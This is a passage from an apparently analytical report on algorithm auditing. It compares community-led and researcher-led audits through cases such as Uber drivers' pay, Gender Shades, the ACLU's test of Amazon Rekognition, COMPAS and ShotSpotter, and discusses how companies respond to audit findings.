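Sock puppets produce tidy data, but as with Haroon's YouTube accounts, real people may behave differently.

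Pitenin's eight simulated users included a remote worker looking for a café and a couple planning a date. The team wrote six versions of each user's request for each of the two areas, 96 in all. Many were several sentences long and included details such as the person's age and length of stay. Some real tourists write like that, but others probably type a few words and then ask follow-up questions.

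The wording of a request considerably affected the recommendations. The team measured the overlap between two sets of recommendations by dividing the number of venues in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.40 when they repeated the same request to the assistant Perplexity, but 0.19 when they reworded it without changing its meaning. A researcher who tests only one wording could mistake its effects for a general property of the assistant.

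The team also used the companies' interfaces for programmers instead of the apps that tourists use, which may have different settings. To save money, they limited Anthropic's Claude to two web searches per answer, and it reached the limit in 97.6% of runs. They disclosed this and found that their conclusions held without Claude's answers. Pitenin cites a review by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that sock-puppet audits often depend on arbitrary choices that researchers don't disclose or justify.

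A log can be complete, with every name correctly matched, even if the simulated users don't resemble real ones. To check whether they do, researchers could collect requests from a few dozen tourists, run them alongside their own and see whether the same venues appear.

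## Organising a community to take part

Mobilisation means bringing affected people together so that they can help run an audit and act on its results. It goes further than recruitment, since a few dozen tourists could supply realistic requests without having any say in the audit. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy list mobilisation among the advantages of community-led audits. The number of participants is a poor measure of it, so organisers could keep track of five things.

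| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number and spread | How many people contribute, and how much of the work the most active tenth do | Counting likes or sign-ups as participants |
| Retention | How many of the people who joined in one month are still active six months later | New members can hide the loss of old ones |
| Skills | Whether members can do a task, such as reading a table of results, that they couldn't do before | Asking people whether they learned something |
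| Decisions | Which of the members' proposals changed the question, the method or the use of the results | Counting meetings |
| Independence | Whether the group can repeat the audit without the researchers' staff, software or money | A promise to hand over the tools |

An audit can recruit few participants and still give them influence over how it is run. Only 45 drivers joined the Colorado audit, but they got the researchers to drop the QR codes. Keeping drivers enrolled matters less when they can hand over several years of records at once.

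### Four audits on Twitter

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* compares four cases in which Twitter users publicly tested or criticised an algorithm. Two were the complaints about Twitter's image cropper and the Apple Card. The third involved ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people the labels an image classifier gave their photos, which were often offensive. The fourth involved Portrait AI, an app that redrew people in the style of old European paintings and often made people of colour look white.

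The researchers collected 17,984 relevant tweets and sorted them into five roles:

- hypothesising: suggesting why the algorithm behaves as it does, or how to test it
- evidence collection: posting a result or a personal experience
- amplification: passing on news and links, or tagging other people
- contextualisation: relating the case to wider social or technical issues
- escalation: reacting emotionally

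They labelled 1,800 tweets by hand and trained software to label the rest, which it did with about 88% accuracy. The very small percentages in the table could therefore be mostly errors.

| | Twitter's cropper | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,160 | 2,286 | 1,226 | 1,687 |
| Tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| Participants who tweeted more than once | 5.9% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
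| Likes | 695,094 | 46,698 | 46,429 | 200,681 |
| Hypothesising | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Escalation | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

Most people tweeted only once. In the cropper case, these people wrote about 84% of the tweets, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate. Tweeting was more concentrated in the Apple Card case, where 13% of participants posted 39% of the tweets. Interest also faded quickly. Users posted 30% of all the cropper tweets on a single day, three days after the first complaint.

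Attention depended much more on who was tweeting. In three of the four cases, only one account ranked in the top ten both for tweets posted and for likes and retweets received. In the Apple Card case, the ten accounts that drew the most attention had a median of about 123,000 followers, compared with about 130 for the other accounts.

A case could attract wide attention without many people testing the algorithm. The cropper case attracted about 15 times as many likes as ImageNet Roulette but fewer evidence tweets, roughly 1,100 compared with 1,500. The Apple Card case produced only about 90 evidence tweets, yet it led to a state investigation. Portrait AI produced about 1,000, though many of the people posting them were just sharing their portraits. The difficulty and risk of running a test probably explain some of the difference. Anyone could upload a photo, but comparing spouses' credit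 limits required a married couple who had both applied for the card, and an application can affect a person's credit rating.

People also worked together less than the word "community" suggests. The 1,440 tweets about Portrait AI belonged to 1,335 separate conversations, although the researchers' keyword search may have missed some replies. Users collaborated more in the cropper case, suggesting changes to each other's tests.

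The researchers defend this kind of involvement, which some people dismiss as "slacktivism" (easy gestures that take the place of real activism). They argue that thousands of short, angry tweets can bring in journalists and regulators. That is plausible, since the three cases with the most publicity led to some kind of action, while Portrait AI's developer only apologised and promised a fix. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of the crowd from that of the famous people who joined in.

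### The Uber drivers' audit

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) audited Uber's pay in the UK. They worked with Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit that drivers already trusted, which helps gig workers obtain and use the data companies hold about them.

Uber used to take a fixed 25% of each fare. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

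Each driver signed a document that let WIE request and receive their Uber data on their behalf. Getting a reply often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files. These had no trip number linking payments to journeys, so the researchers matched the two by time. They also built a tool that let WIE staff without technical skills process the files themselves. The final dataset covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

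The project took two years, and two of the researchers regularly spent days at WIE's office. They turned the data into charts, which a researcher and an organiser discussed with 15 drivers in a session. Some drivers suspected that rejecting bad jobs made the app offer them fewer, so the researchers compared pay with acceptance rates. Drivers also asked about unpaid waiting and Uber's share of fares. It is hard to tell how much the session changed the analysis, because the researchers had already picked out several of these measures while working with WIE.

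An audit that used Uber's definition of working time would have missed most of the fall in drivers' hourly pay. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, but an employment tribunal had ruled that waiting for a job also counts. Drivers called the tribunal's version on the chart "the real line". With waiting included, average hourly pay fell by 14% in the year after dynamic pricing was introduced, from £22.20 to £19.06. On Uber's definition, it fell by only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures allow for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel.

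Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. But its mean share stayed at 25%, because on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Both Uber's claim that its average had not changed and drivers' claim that it often took more than 25% were therefore correct.

Uber also kept a larger share of the more expensive fares. The amount it kept after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. Binns and colleagues do not describe this figure as adjusted for inflation, so part of the increase may reflect rising prices.

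Among 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell by 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one among all drivers, but their published figures show the opposite, perhaps because they adjusted for inflation only in the figures for all drivers.

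Their finding that pay became unpredictable is weaker. They trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, but one trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. All three training years came before dynamic pricing, so the −54 may be partly due to flaws in the models.

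The sample is small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and drivers who sign up with WIE may have had more trouble with Uber than others. The researchers used only data that Uber sent from October 2023 onwards, after dynamic pricing had begun. Drivers whose pay had dropped the most may therefore have been the keenest to join, which would exaggerate the fall in pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing too, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay or waiting time. The changes in Uber's share of individual fares are much easier to attribute to dynamic pricing.

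The taxi news site TaxiPoint reported that an Uber spokesperson said the company did "not recognise the figures" and that its UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March. Whether hourly pay fell can't be determined from that total.

WIE's campaign has continued since the audit. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange International has filed a case in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The case is a good sign for independence, although the organisation had challenged Uber before the audit. Drivers join by filling in an online form and then receive updates by email (Worker Info Exchange International, *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*), so the number who join will be a poor guide to how many help to run the case.

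Part of the Uber audit was modelled on the Shipt Calculator, which Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland described in 2022. They developed it with worker groups so that workers at the delivery company Shipt could track their pay and share combined figures. Binns and colleagues note that a new pay algorithm at Shipt also affected workers unevenly, which no worker could have discovered from their own pay alone. Shipt workers could use the calculator themselves, whereas the Uber drivers relied on WIE to obtain their files and on researchers to analyse them. In return, the drivers got information that Uber's app hid from them, such as the passenger's fare.

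### Eticas's method

WIE already had members, but many auditors have to find a community to work with. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms together with civil-society groups, has developed a method for this. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, set out nine steps:

1. Choose a system to audit.
2. Study how people use it and what harm it might do.
3. List everyone who runs it or feels its effects.
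4. Check what data the auditors can legally obtain.
5. Form alliances with affected people and the groups that represent them.
6. Design the method.
7. Collect the data.
8. Analyse them.
9. Recommend changes.

They also advise planning the audit around whatever the community wants to do next, such as bringing a lawsuit.

The community's role depends heavily on the audit technique. In an experiment, members can help design and run the tests. When auditors review source code or use software to collect a website's output, members only advise and observe, so an audit could follow all nine steps and still be mostly researcher-led.

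Eticas's audits vary in this way. For its audit of Azul, an insurance company's tool that estimates people's age and weight from their faces, Eticas chose the subject and ran a pilot study with photos from the internet before looking for an organisation that could help it reach people with Down syndrome. In Spain, by contrast, an audit of Uber, Bolt and Cabify began with its partners' concerns, according to Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*. One partner, Taxi Project, works to improve conditions for taxi workers, who compete with those platforms. Eticas thought the platforms' own drivers and passengers in low-income areas were most at risk, so the partner and the affected community were not the same.

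People affected by an algorithm sometimes don't know it exists. With help from Iridia, a prisoners' rights group, Eticas examined RisCanvi, an algorithm that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Their interviews suggested that the people it affected were the least aware of it, so an open call for complaints about the algorithm would probably have failed.

These examples show that local organisations can provide contacts and knowledge that auditors lack. But Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe their own organisation's work and did not compare it with audits that had no community partner. In December 2025 Eticas released a guide for groups that want to run such audits (Women in AI, *Empowering Communities to Audit AI*, 2025). A good test of the method would be whether groups can use the guide without Eticas's help.

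### Judgements that a bias metric leaves out

A bias metric can show that a housing system offers flats to one group less often than to another, but not how serious a wrong refusal is or whether the system should make up for past discrimination.

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked people to make judgements like these about 13 government uses of AI. They report results from 110 participants, but elsewhere give the number as 130. Each person judged up to three descriptions. The participants were paid workers from Prolific, not residents living under these systems. They had watched a video about AI bias and answered two questions about it correctly.

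Participants rated the risk of a mistake, on a scale from 1 to 5, at 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy. They tended to see more risk where the researchers did, but the link was weak. Each extra point on the researchers' five-point severity scale was associated with an extra 0.14 of a point on the participants' scale.

In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one of the groups that the researchers thought might be harmed, but on average they found only about half of those groups. They usually noticed risks to racial and ethnic minorities, but often missed risks connected with age or being a parent. Auditors should therefore not assume that a general crowd will identify every group at risk.

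Nearly four in five participants agreed that AI should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities, and 74% rejected the idea of using only objective data. Equal results for every group might not satisfy these people. Some answers are hard to interpret, though. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those needs. At least about four in ten must have agreed with both statements.

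The evidence from Jackson and colleagues supports the claim that people can give different and mostly sensible answers about different systems. Their conclusion, that lay auditors bring hidden conflicts of values to light, goes further than this. Participants had seen sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker concerned about housing and employment, which may have encouraged them to think about inequality. The study had no group discussions, where people from an affected neighbourhood might have argued about what the system should do.

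### The costs of taking part

Participants often do much of the work unpaid. Twitter's users tested its image-cropping tool for free, and the later bounty paid only the winners. Eticas Foundation recommends giving partner organisations a contract, credit for their work and, where possible, payment. This is fairer than relying on goodwill, but paying an organisation doesn't guarantee that any money reaches the participants.

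Some participants also have to face upsetting material. People often tried ImageNet Roulette on photos of themselves, so someone who documented a racist label could also be its target. Eticas's audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report gender-based violence, included interviews with 31 women. Because the subject was sensitive, Eticas hired someone from the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors, to conduct them. In an audit of chatbots or image generators, organisers could hide material until a reviewer chooses to open it, and let people skip a topic without losing pay. These precautions are sensible, but none of these audits tested whether they reduce distress.

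Workers also risk losing their income if a company retaliates. Binns and colleagues discussed this danger with WIE and took legal advice, which suggested that Uber had little basis for a claim over trade secrets. That advice protects the organisation more than the individual driver. Uber also knew whose data it had sent, so removing names afterwards could not hide which drivers had asked for their records from the company.

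For some drivers, the files covered nearly a decade of work. WIE kept the processing tool on an office laptop that only a senior member of staff could use. The researchers received records without names or email addresses, each with a scrambled ID that only WIE or the driver could trace back. This limits what researchers and outsiders can learn, but Uber still has the originals, so it could probably recognise drivers in any detailed trip records that the researchers published.

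Removing names may not protect a whole community. Eticas obtained a dataset from a Roma support organisation showing where Roma communities live in Spain, to study whether ride-hailing apps treat Roma neighbourhoods differently. The same data could help someone who wanted to clear an informal settlement. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend publishing only aggregated or synthetic data and making people apply to see the rest. Even aggregated data could be dangerous here if they identified a small area.

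Handling people's data carefully doesn't give them a say. In the Uber audit, 258 drivers supplied records, but only 15 attended the session about what to measure. The paper's five authors are all Oxford researchers, and they thank WIE's organisers and the drivers in the acknowledgements. Many drivers may have been happy to sign a form and leave the rest to others. WIE uses the results in its campaigns.

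One remedy is to show participants early results while there is still time to change the analysis. Binns and colleagues discussed with drivers and WIE why some people's pay had fallen and others' had not, which led to further tests. These showed no clear difference between the two groups in experience or hours worked, but drivers whose pay had not fallen tended to accept slightly more jobs. A short survey of all 258 drivers could have shown how many wanted to join such discussions.

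## Getting the audited organisation to respond

Auditors can share their results with participants, but they usually can't make the audited organisation act on them. People call almost any consequence of an audit its "impact", even ones as different as a newspaper article and a court order. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and governments. Most of the examples in this table come from that review.

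| Outcome | What happens | Example | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Outsiders learn about the finding | ProPublica's audit of COMPAS told many people for the first time that courts use risk scores | An answer from the company |
| Reply | The organisation accepts, explains or disputes the finding | Amazon disputed the settings in the ACLU's face recognition test | Any change |
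| Change | The organisation alters or withdraws the system | HireVue said it would stop using facial analysis | Help for people the old system harmed |
| Redress | Harmed people get compensation or a new decision | England's exam regulator reversed the A-level grades that an algorithm had set | A rule that prevents a repeat |
| Binding decision | A court or regulator orders or forbids something | A court stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut disabled people's benefits | A check that the organisation obeys |

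An organisation can skip some of these stages, or act for reasons largely unrelated to the audit. HireVue announced its change only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits within days of the Apple Card complaints, although New York's regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.

Most academic audits seem to stop at publication or media coverage. Birhane and colleagues found that the effects of these audits were often unclear, though some take years to appear, and that academics rarely presented findings with demands for concrete change. Auditors also have few tools for the later stages of an audit. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 auditing tools, of which over 100 analysed a system's performance, about a dozen supported advocacy and only two helped auditors communicate results.

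### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The clearest measurements of how companies respond come from Gender Shades, an audit of software that labels faces as male or female. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on photos of members of parliament. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on the group they labelled most accurately.

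In December 2017, the researchers sent the companies the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times published the results, with names, 52 days later. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took about 190 days.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

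| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

This is good evidence that the audit led to improvements, partly because IBM and Microsoft mentioned it when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Kairos had also publicly responded to the first audit.

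The companies fixed what the audit had measured. A later US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. IBM also tried to improve its data by building a dataset from Flickr photos whose owners had not agreed to that use.

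Some critics opposed improving face analysis because it could make police surveillance more effective. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. These decisions followed weeks of protests over racism, so it is hard to say how much the audit contributed.

### Whether participation brings more accountability

Supporters of community-led audits argue that organisations find a research paper easier to ignore than the people they affect. Birhane and colleagues' review gives this some support. In that review, audits by journalists and civil-society groups led to visible results more often than academic audits did, and the auditors' relationships with affected people seemed to be one of the strongest influences on whether an audit got results.

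However, a civil-society audit isn't necessarily community-led. The ACLU, for example, speaks for people face recognition might harm, but its own staff designed and ran the test of Amazon's software. The review also covered 341 academic studies but only a few prominent organisations outside universities, including two newsrooms and six civil-society groups. Such organisations are often well known because some of their audits succeeded. Birhane and colleagues themselves conclude that the type of auditor matters less than the audit's goal, target, design, communication and scope.

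*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 auditors. According to Ojewale and colleagues, 62% used existing software tools, but only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. These figures do not measure what the audits achieved. The survey, the review and the follow-up to Gender Shades all lack a direct comparison of community-led and researcher-led audits.

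Individual cases don't settle whether researcher-led or community-led audits are better at getting companies to respond. Gender Shades was researcher-led and got three companies to change their products. Uber drivers had much more say in the audit of their pay, yet Uber replied that it did not recognise the figures. Cost may explain the difference, since retraining a classifier is much cheaper than raising the pay of 100,000 drivers. Twitter dropped its image cropper after both user complaints and a study by its own researchers, so it is unclear how much each influenced the decision.

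A fair test would follow a set of audits from the start, including those that never became public knowledge, and record what stage each one reached. It would also need to compare audits whose recommended changes were similarly expensive.

### Courts and regulators

Participation has a clearer role in court, where someone usually has to show that they were harmed. The Idaho case depended on people who faced losing their benefits. Researchers can supply the analysis for such a case, but they can't normally bring it themselves.

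Regulators can act on a pattern without waiting for a victim to sue. Birhane and colleagues credit audits by ProPublica and The Markup with contributing to a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. The settlement also assigned an outside firm to review Facebook's compliance, which few audits achieve.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex. The evidence came from something close to a researcher-led audit, in which the campaign group Global Witness bought advertisements and recorded how many men and women saw each one. The institute's rulings aren't binding, so Facebook's owner, Meta, was not obliged to change anything.

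The drivers' case against Uber in Amsterdam could show how much weight a court gives to records that workers volunteer. The European Commission's December 2025 fine against X is binding, but the part about researchers concerned their access to data, not an audit's findings.

### Audits that inform people without ending the argument

Geiger and colleagues examine Gender Shades and audits of COMPAS, Pymetrics and ShotSpotter. All four raised public awareness, but none ended the wider dispute.

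Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that ProPublica should not have judged the tool by how often it wrongly labelled people high-risk. It said its scores were fair because a given score meant the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right about the numbers, as this invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
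| Rearrested | 500 | 250 |
| Labelled high-risk and rearrested | 300 | 150 |
| Labelled high-risk but not rearrested | 200 | 100 |
| Share of high-risk labels that were correct | 300 / 500 = 60% | 150 / 250 = 60% |
| Share of people not rearrested who had a high-risk label | 200 / 500 = 40% | 100 / 750 = 13% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people in group A who are not rearrested are three times as likely to get one. The rearrest figures can also be disputed, because they may reflect whom the police choose to arrest as well as what defendants do. Defendants also challenged COMPAS in court and lost, because it only made recommendations to the judges who decided their cases.

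Pymetrics, which sells games that employers use to screen job applicants, paid a university team to audit it. The team checked the company's source code and confirmed that it applied the "four-fifths rule". Under this American rule of thumb, regulators may look more closely if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's.

The audit tested sex and race separately, which can hide discrimination against particular combinations of the two. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply. If 12% of white men and Black women pass, but 8% of white women and Black men do, the overall pass rate is 10% for each sex and each race. Yet Black men pass at two thirds the rate of white men. The auditors argued that the relevant regulators did not recognise such combinations, but Geiger and colleagues point out that several other jurisdictions do.

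ShotSpotter uses microphones to alert police to gunfire. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, studied 21 months of police records and found that 86% of responses to alerts ended without any reported crime. A study that ShotSpotter commissioned objected that a gun crime could have happened even if officers filed no report.

ShotSpotter publicly claimed 97% accuracy. If 97 of every 100 alerts were real gunfire and only 14 led to a crime report, officers must have found nothing to report after at least 83 real shootings. People could have fired and left before the police arrived, but ShotSpotter would need other evidence that the gunfire was real, such as bullet casings or recordings that outsiders can check. It offered the ACLU its source code without the data, and the ACLU declined because the code alone could not show whether the alerts were accurate.

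### The ACLU and Amazon's 99% threshold

In July 2018, the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and got 28 false matches. According to WHYY's *Facial recognition software wrongly identifies 28 lawmakers as crime suspects*, the figure for people of colour was 39%, although they made up only 20% of Congress. If 39% was their share of the false matches, the software falsely matched about 10% of members of colour, compared with 4% of other members. That is a large disparity, though it depends on only 11 people. If the software were equally likely to mismatch any member, a share this high would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

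Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score, and users can set the lowest score they will accept. *About-Face*, from the American watchdog group POGO, explains that each company's software has its own scale, so a score of 80% doesn't simply mean an 80% chance of being right. Raising this threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

The ACLU used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon's advice then changed twice in two days:

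- In June 2017 Amazon and a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions for searching arrest photos with a threshold of 85%, according to a timeline from the ACLU (2018).
- On 26 July 2018, the day the ACLU announced its results, Amazon said it advised police to use at least 95%. A spokesperson said 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", as Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports.
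- On 27 July an Amazon manager, Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, recommended 99%.

Amazon also reran the test at a 99% confidence threshold, with about 30 times as many faces, and got no false matches. This is good evidence that a strict threshold prevents most false matches. But a count of false matches doesn't measure how many true matches the software missed, and police who lose leads have a reason to lower the threshold.

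The dispute therefore depended on what police did. The sheriff's office in Washington County, the only police customer Gizmodo knew of at the time, said it did not set or use a threshold. Business Insider cites a Washington Post investigation which found that deputies saw five possible matches for every search, however low the scores, and did not see the scores. POGO adds that Amazon had helped develop this arrangement.

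These facts seriously weaken Amazon's objection, because its customer was using looser settings than the ACLU had. But 28 out of 535 is still not an error rate for police work. When deputies see five faces, at least four are usually wrong, so the result depends on how carefully the deputies choose. To find out how often police pursue the wrong person, auditors would need records of the searches, of the matches officers followed up and of what they later learned.

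### Answering a company's objections

Amazon raised further objections when Raji and Buolamwini published their follow-up to Gender Shades. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, the company said the researchers had tested the wrong feature, because labelling a face as male or female is different from identifying a person. That difference does limit what the audit showed about police searches, but the audit still found errors in the labelling.

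Amazon also said the researchers had used an outdated version of the software. But Amazon released the improved version in November, three months after the researchers' test, so the later version can't show that the August results were wrong. Amazon's own test of 12,000 photos found no significant difference in accuracy across six ethnic groups. But Amazon published no error rates, and it grouped people by ethnicity instead of skin tone, so outsiders can't compare the two tests properly.

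IBM's reply shows how much a confidence threshold can change an error rate. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17.0% for darker-skinned women, while IBM reported 3.5% from its own version of the test, which counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Suppose software gets 17 of 100 faces wrong. If the company leaves out 40 uncertain answers, 15 of which are wrong, only 2 errors remain in 60 answers, or 3.3%. The lower rate is useful to a customer who can ignore uncertain answers, but not to one who needs an answer for every face.

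Auditors can prepare for most objections by collecting the right evidence before they publish.

| Objection | Evidence that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| The sample isn't typical | Records of ordinary use, or results from several samples |
| The behaviour isn't a failure | A definition fixed in advance, with results under the company's definition as well |
| The settings were wrong | Results at the default and recommended settings, and proof of what customers use |
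| The version was out of date | The date and version of every test, and a rerun on the new version |
| The audit tested the wrong feature | A separate test of the feature that people use for the disputed purpose |
| The records are incomplete | A check of some missing cases, and an estimate of how many would reverse the result |

Affected people and workers can be especially helpful with settings, because they may know how an organisation uses a system in practice. They can also say which definition of failure matters to them, though the organisation doesn't have to accept it.

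### How companies handle findings from users

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI systems. Five said they wanted users' own words partly to persuade colleagues that a problem deserved attention. One said that users' bad experiences and feedback were more persuasive to business owners than numbers were.

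Yet all 12 interviewees also said they needed clear figures to get findings accepted. When one could offer only "a complex story" instead of a percentage, a product manager called this distracting and counterproductive. Six of the 12 raised concerns about publicity, including one who described managers' fear of it after users had looked for the worst possible output and posted it on social media. One interviewee said a report from users would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us".

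Eight interviewees said their companies would prioritise some users' findings over others'. One said that priority depended entirely on users' "yelling power", and that the business team would have to put a large group from a major research institute ahead of a single community college student.

Requiring large-scale evidence can exclude small communities. At one interviewee's company, data scientists wanted such evidence before approving research with a new group, but the company had none because it had never considered that group as users. A community could break this deadlock by collecting its own data, since even a modest number of well-documented cases might justify a larger study.

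These interviewees all worked in the United States and cared about fairness, so companies in general may well be less receptive. Their accounts still suggest that a report to a company should combine a few users' stories with a figure the company can track.

Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, in which researchers report a fault privately and publish it if the company misses a deadline. Gender Shades did something similar, but published its results even where a company had already responded. A private report without a deadline lets the company decide whether anyone else hears about the problem. But if people are in immediate danger, auditors may need to warn them before the company fixes the problem.

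### To whom auditors answer

Auditors have their own interests. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that an audited company can compromise auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, and can use a confidentiality agreement to keep unwelcome findings secret. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a wider industry driven largely by traditional audit firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital.

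The Pymetrics audit shows that disclosing funding isn't always enough to settle doubts about an audit's independence. The university team published its contract, budget and agreed scope, but Pymetrics employees were co-authors of the paper, and the company later advertised itself as independently audited. Critics said the auditors had accepted too many of Pymetrics' standards. Their protests led the conference that had published the paper to introduce rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and to state that it did not endorse audited products.

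In that case, other researchers held the auditors to account after their work had passed peer review. Such pressure works best on auditors who care about their academic reputation, and has less effect on a consultancy whose reports stay confidential.

Auditors without a contract are freer to choose their questions and publish the answers, but they still need money. ProPublica and The Markup rely on foundations and private donors. Academics need publications, which may explain why many move on once a paper appears. A campaign group and its members may be reluctant to publish a result that clears the company they are campaigning against.

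Participants can hold auditors to account only if they have some power over the work, such as a right to withdraw their data or a vote on what the group publishes. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* recounts that community groups in the early civil-rights audits sometimes met the organisations they had tested to discuss the findings. Such a meeting lets the organisation correct mistakes, but a private one can also become an opportunity to soften the conclusions. Publishing the organisation's full reply alongside the audit would reduce that risk.

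Regulators could supervise auditors more formally. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends accrediting auditors, requiring disclosure and involving affected people more. Accreditation might stop companies from hiring the least demanding auditor. But if it became a condition for publishing an audit or getting data, it could exclude a tenants' group or a drivers' union that can't afford the process. Disclosure is cheaper, and even a small group can state who paid for its audit, who chose the question and who could have stopped publication.

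## Combining the two kinds of audit

In a hybrid audit, the community and the researchers agree in advance who chooses the question, who collects the evidence and who can stop publication. The table compares four ways to divide the work.

| Design | Community's part | Researchers' part | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers find problems, researchers test them | Report problems they meet | Test some of them on new cases | Ideas from everyday use and a controlled test | Time, and any problem researchers can't reproduce |
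| Open call beside a panel | Send reports whenever they like | Recruit a panel and record its ordinary use | Rare problems from the call, failure rates from the panel | Money, since organisers have to recruit twice |
| Random assignment of volunteers | Use the system with a tool that changes one thing | Choose what to change and assign people by chance | Real accounts and evidence about causes | Results that hold for all users, and most of the volunteers' influence |
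| Researchers' tools, community's questions | Choose what to ask and judge the answers | Build the software and keep it running | The community's priorities and records in a standard form | Questions the tool can't handle |

Users complained about Twitter's image cropper and researchers then tested it, but nobody had planned this handover. Organisers who plan one can ask volunteers to save the exact input and settings, which makes a problem easier to reproduce. Researchers will still be unable to test some problems, for instance because a fault appears only on accounts with years of history, or because the company changes the system before the tests begin. They should list these as untested, or readers may assume the tests ruled them out.

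### An open call beside a panel

If a chatbot gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 uses, a panel that records 5,000 uses has a 61% chance of missing it. A million uses by the public would produce about 100 such answers. Even if only one in 20 led to a report, the organisers of an open call would receive about five reports.

Unlike the open call, the panel records uses that went well. It can also show how readily each group reports harm, which auditors need to know before they compare groups' shares of the reports. Suppose the records of a 2,000-person panel show that the chatbot harmed 40 women and 40 men, and that 12 of the women and six of the men also reported this to the open call. The women sent 0.3 reports per harm, and the average across both groups was 0.225, so women reported about 1.33 times as readily as average. Because these counts are small, the auditors should also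 try values well above 1.33. They should count mistaken reports too.

*MonitrLLM* suggests a cheaper version that needs only one group of people. They would choose which chatbot conversations to report, and software would also save a random fraction of their conversations. Comparing the failure rates in the two samples would show how much voluntary reporting skews the measured failure rate for these people. But in this system a conversation counts as a failure only if the user indicates that it didn't meet their goal, so somebody would have to ask users about the randomly saved conversations too.

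### Mozilla's experiment with YouTube's buttons

During Mozilla's earlier research with volunteers, including the 2021 study of regretted videos, people said they did not feel in control of what YouTube recommended. Mozilla then ran an experiment to test whether the several buttons YouTube offers for controlling recommendations worked. Volunteers had helped to raise the question, but Mozilla chose the conditions and the measure of success.

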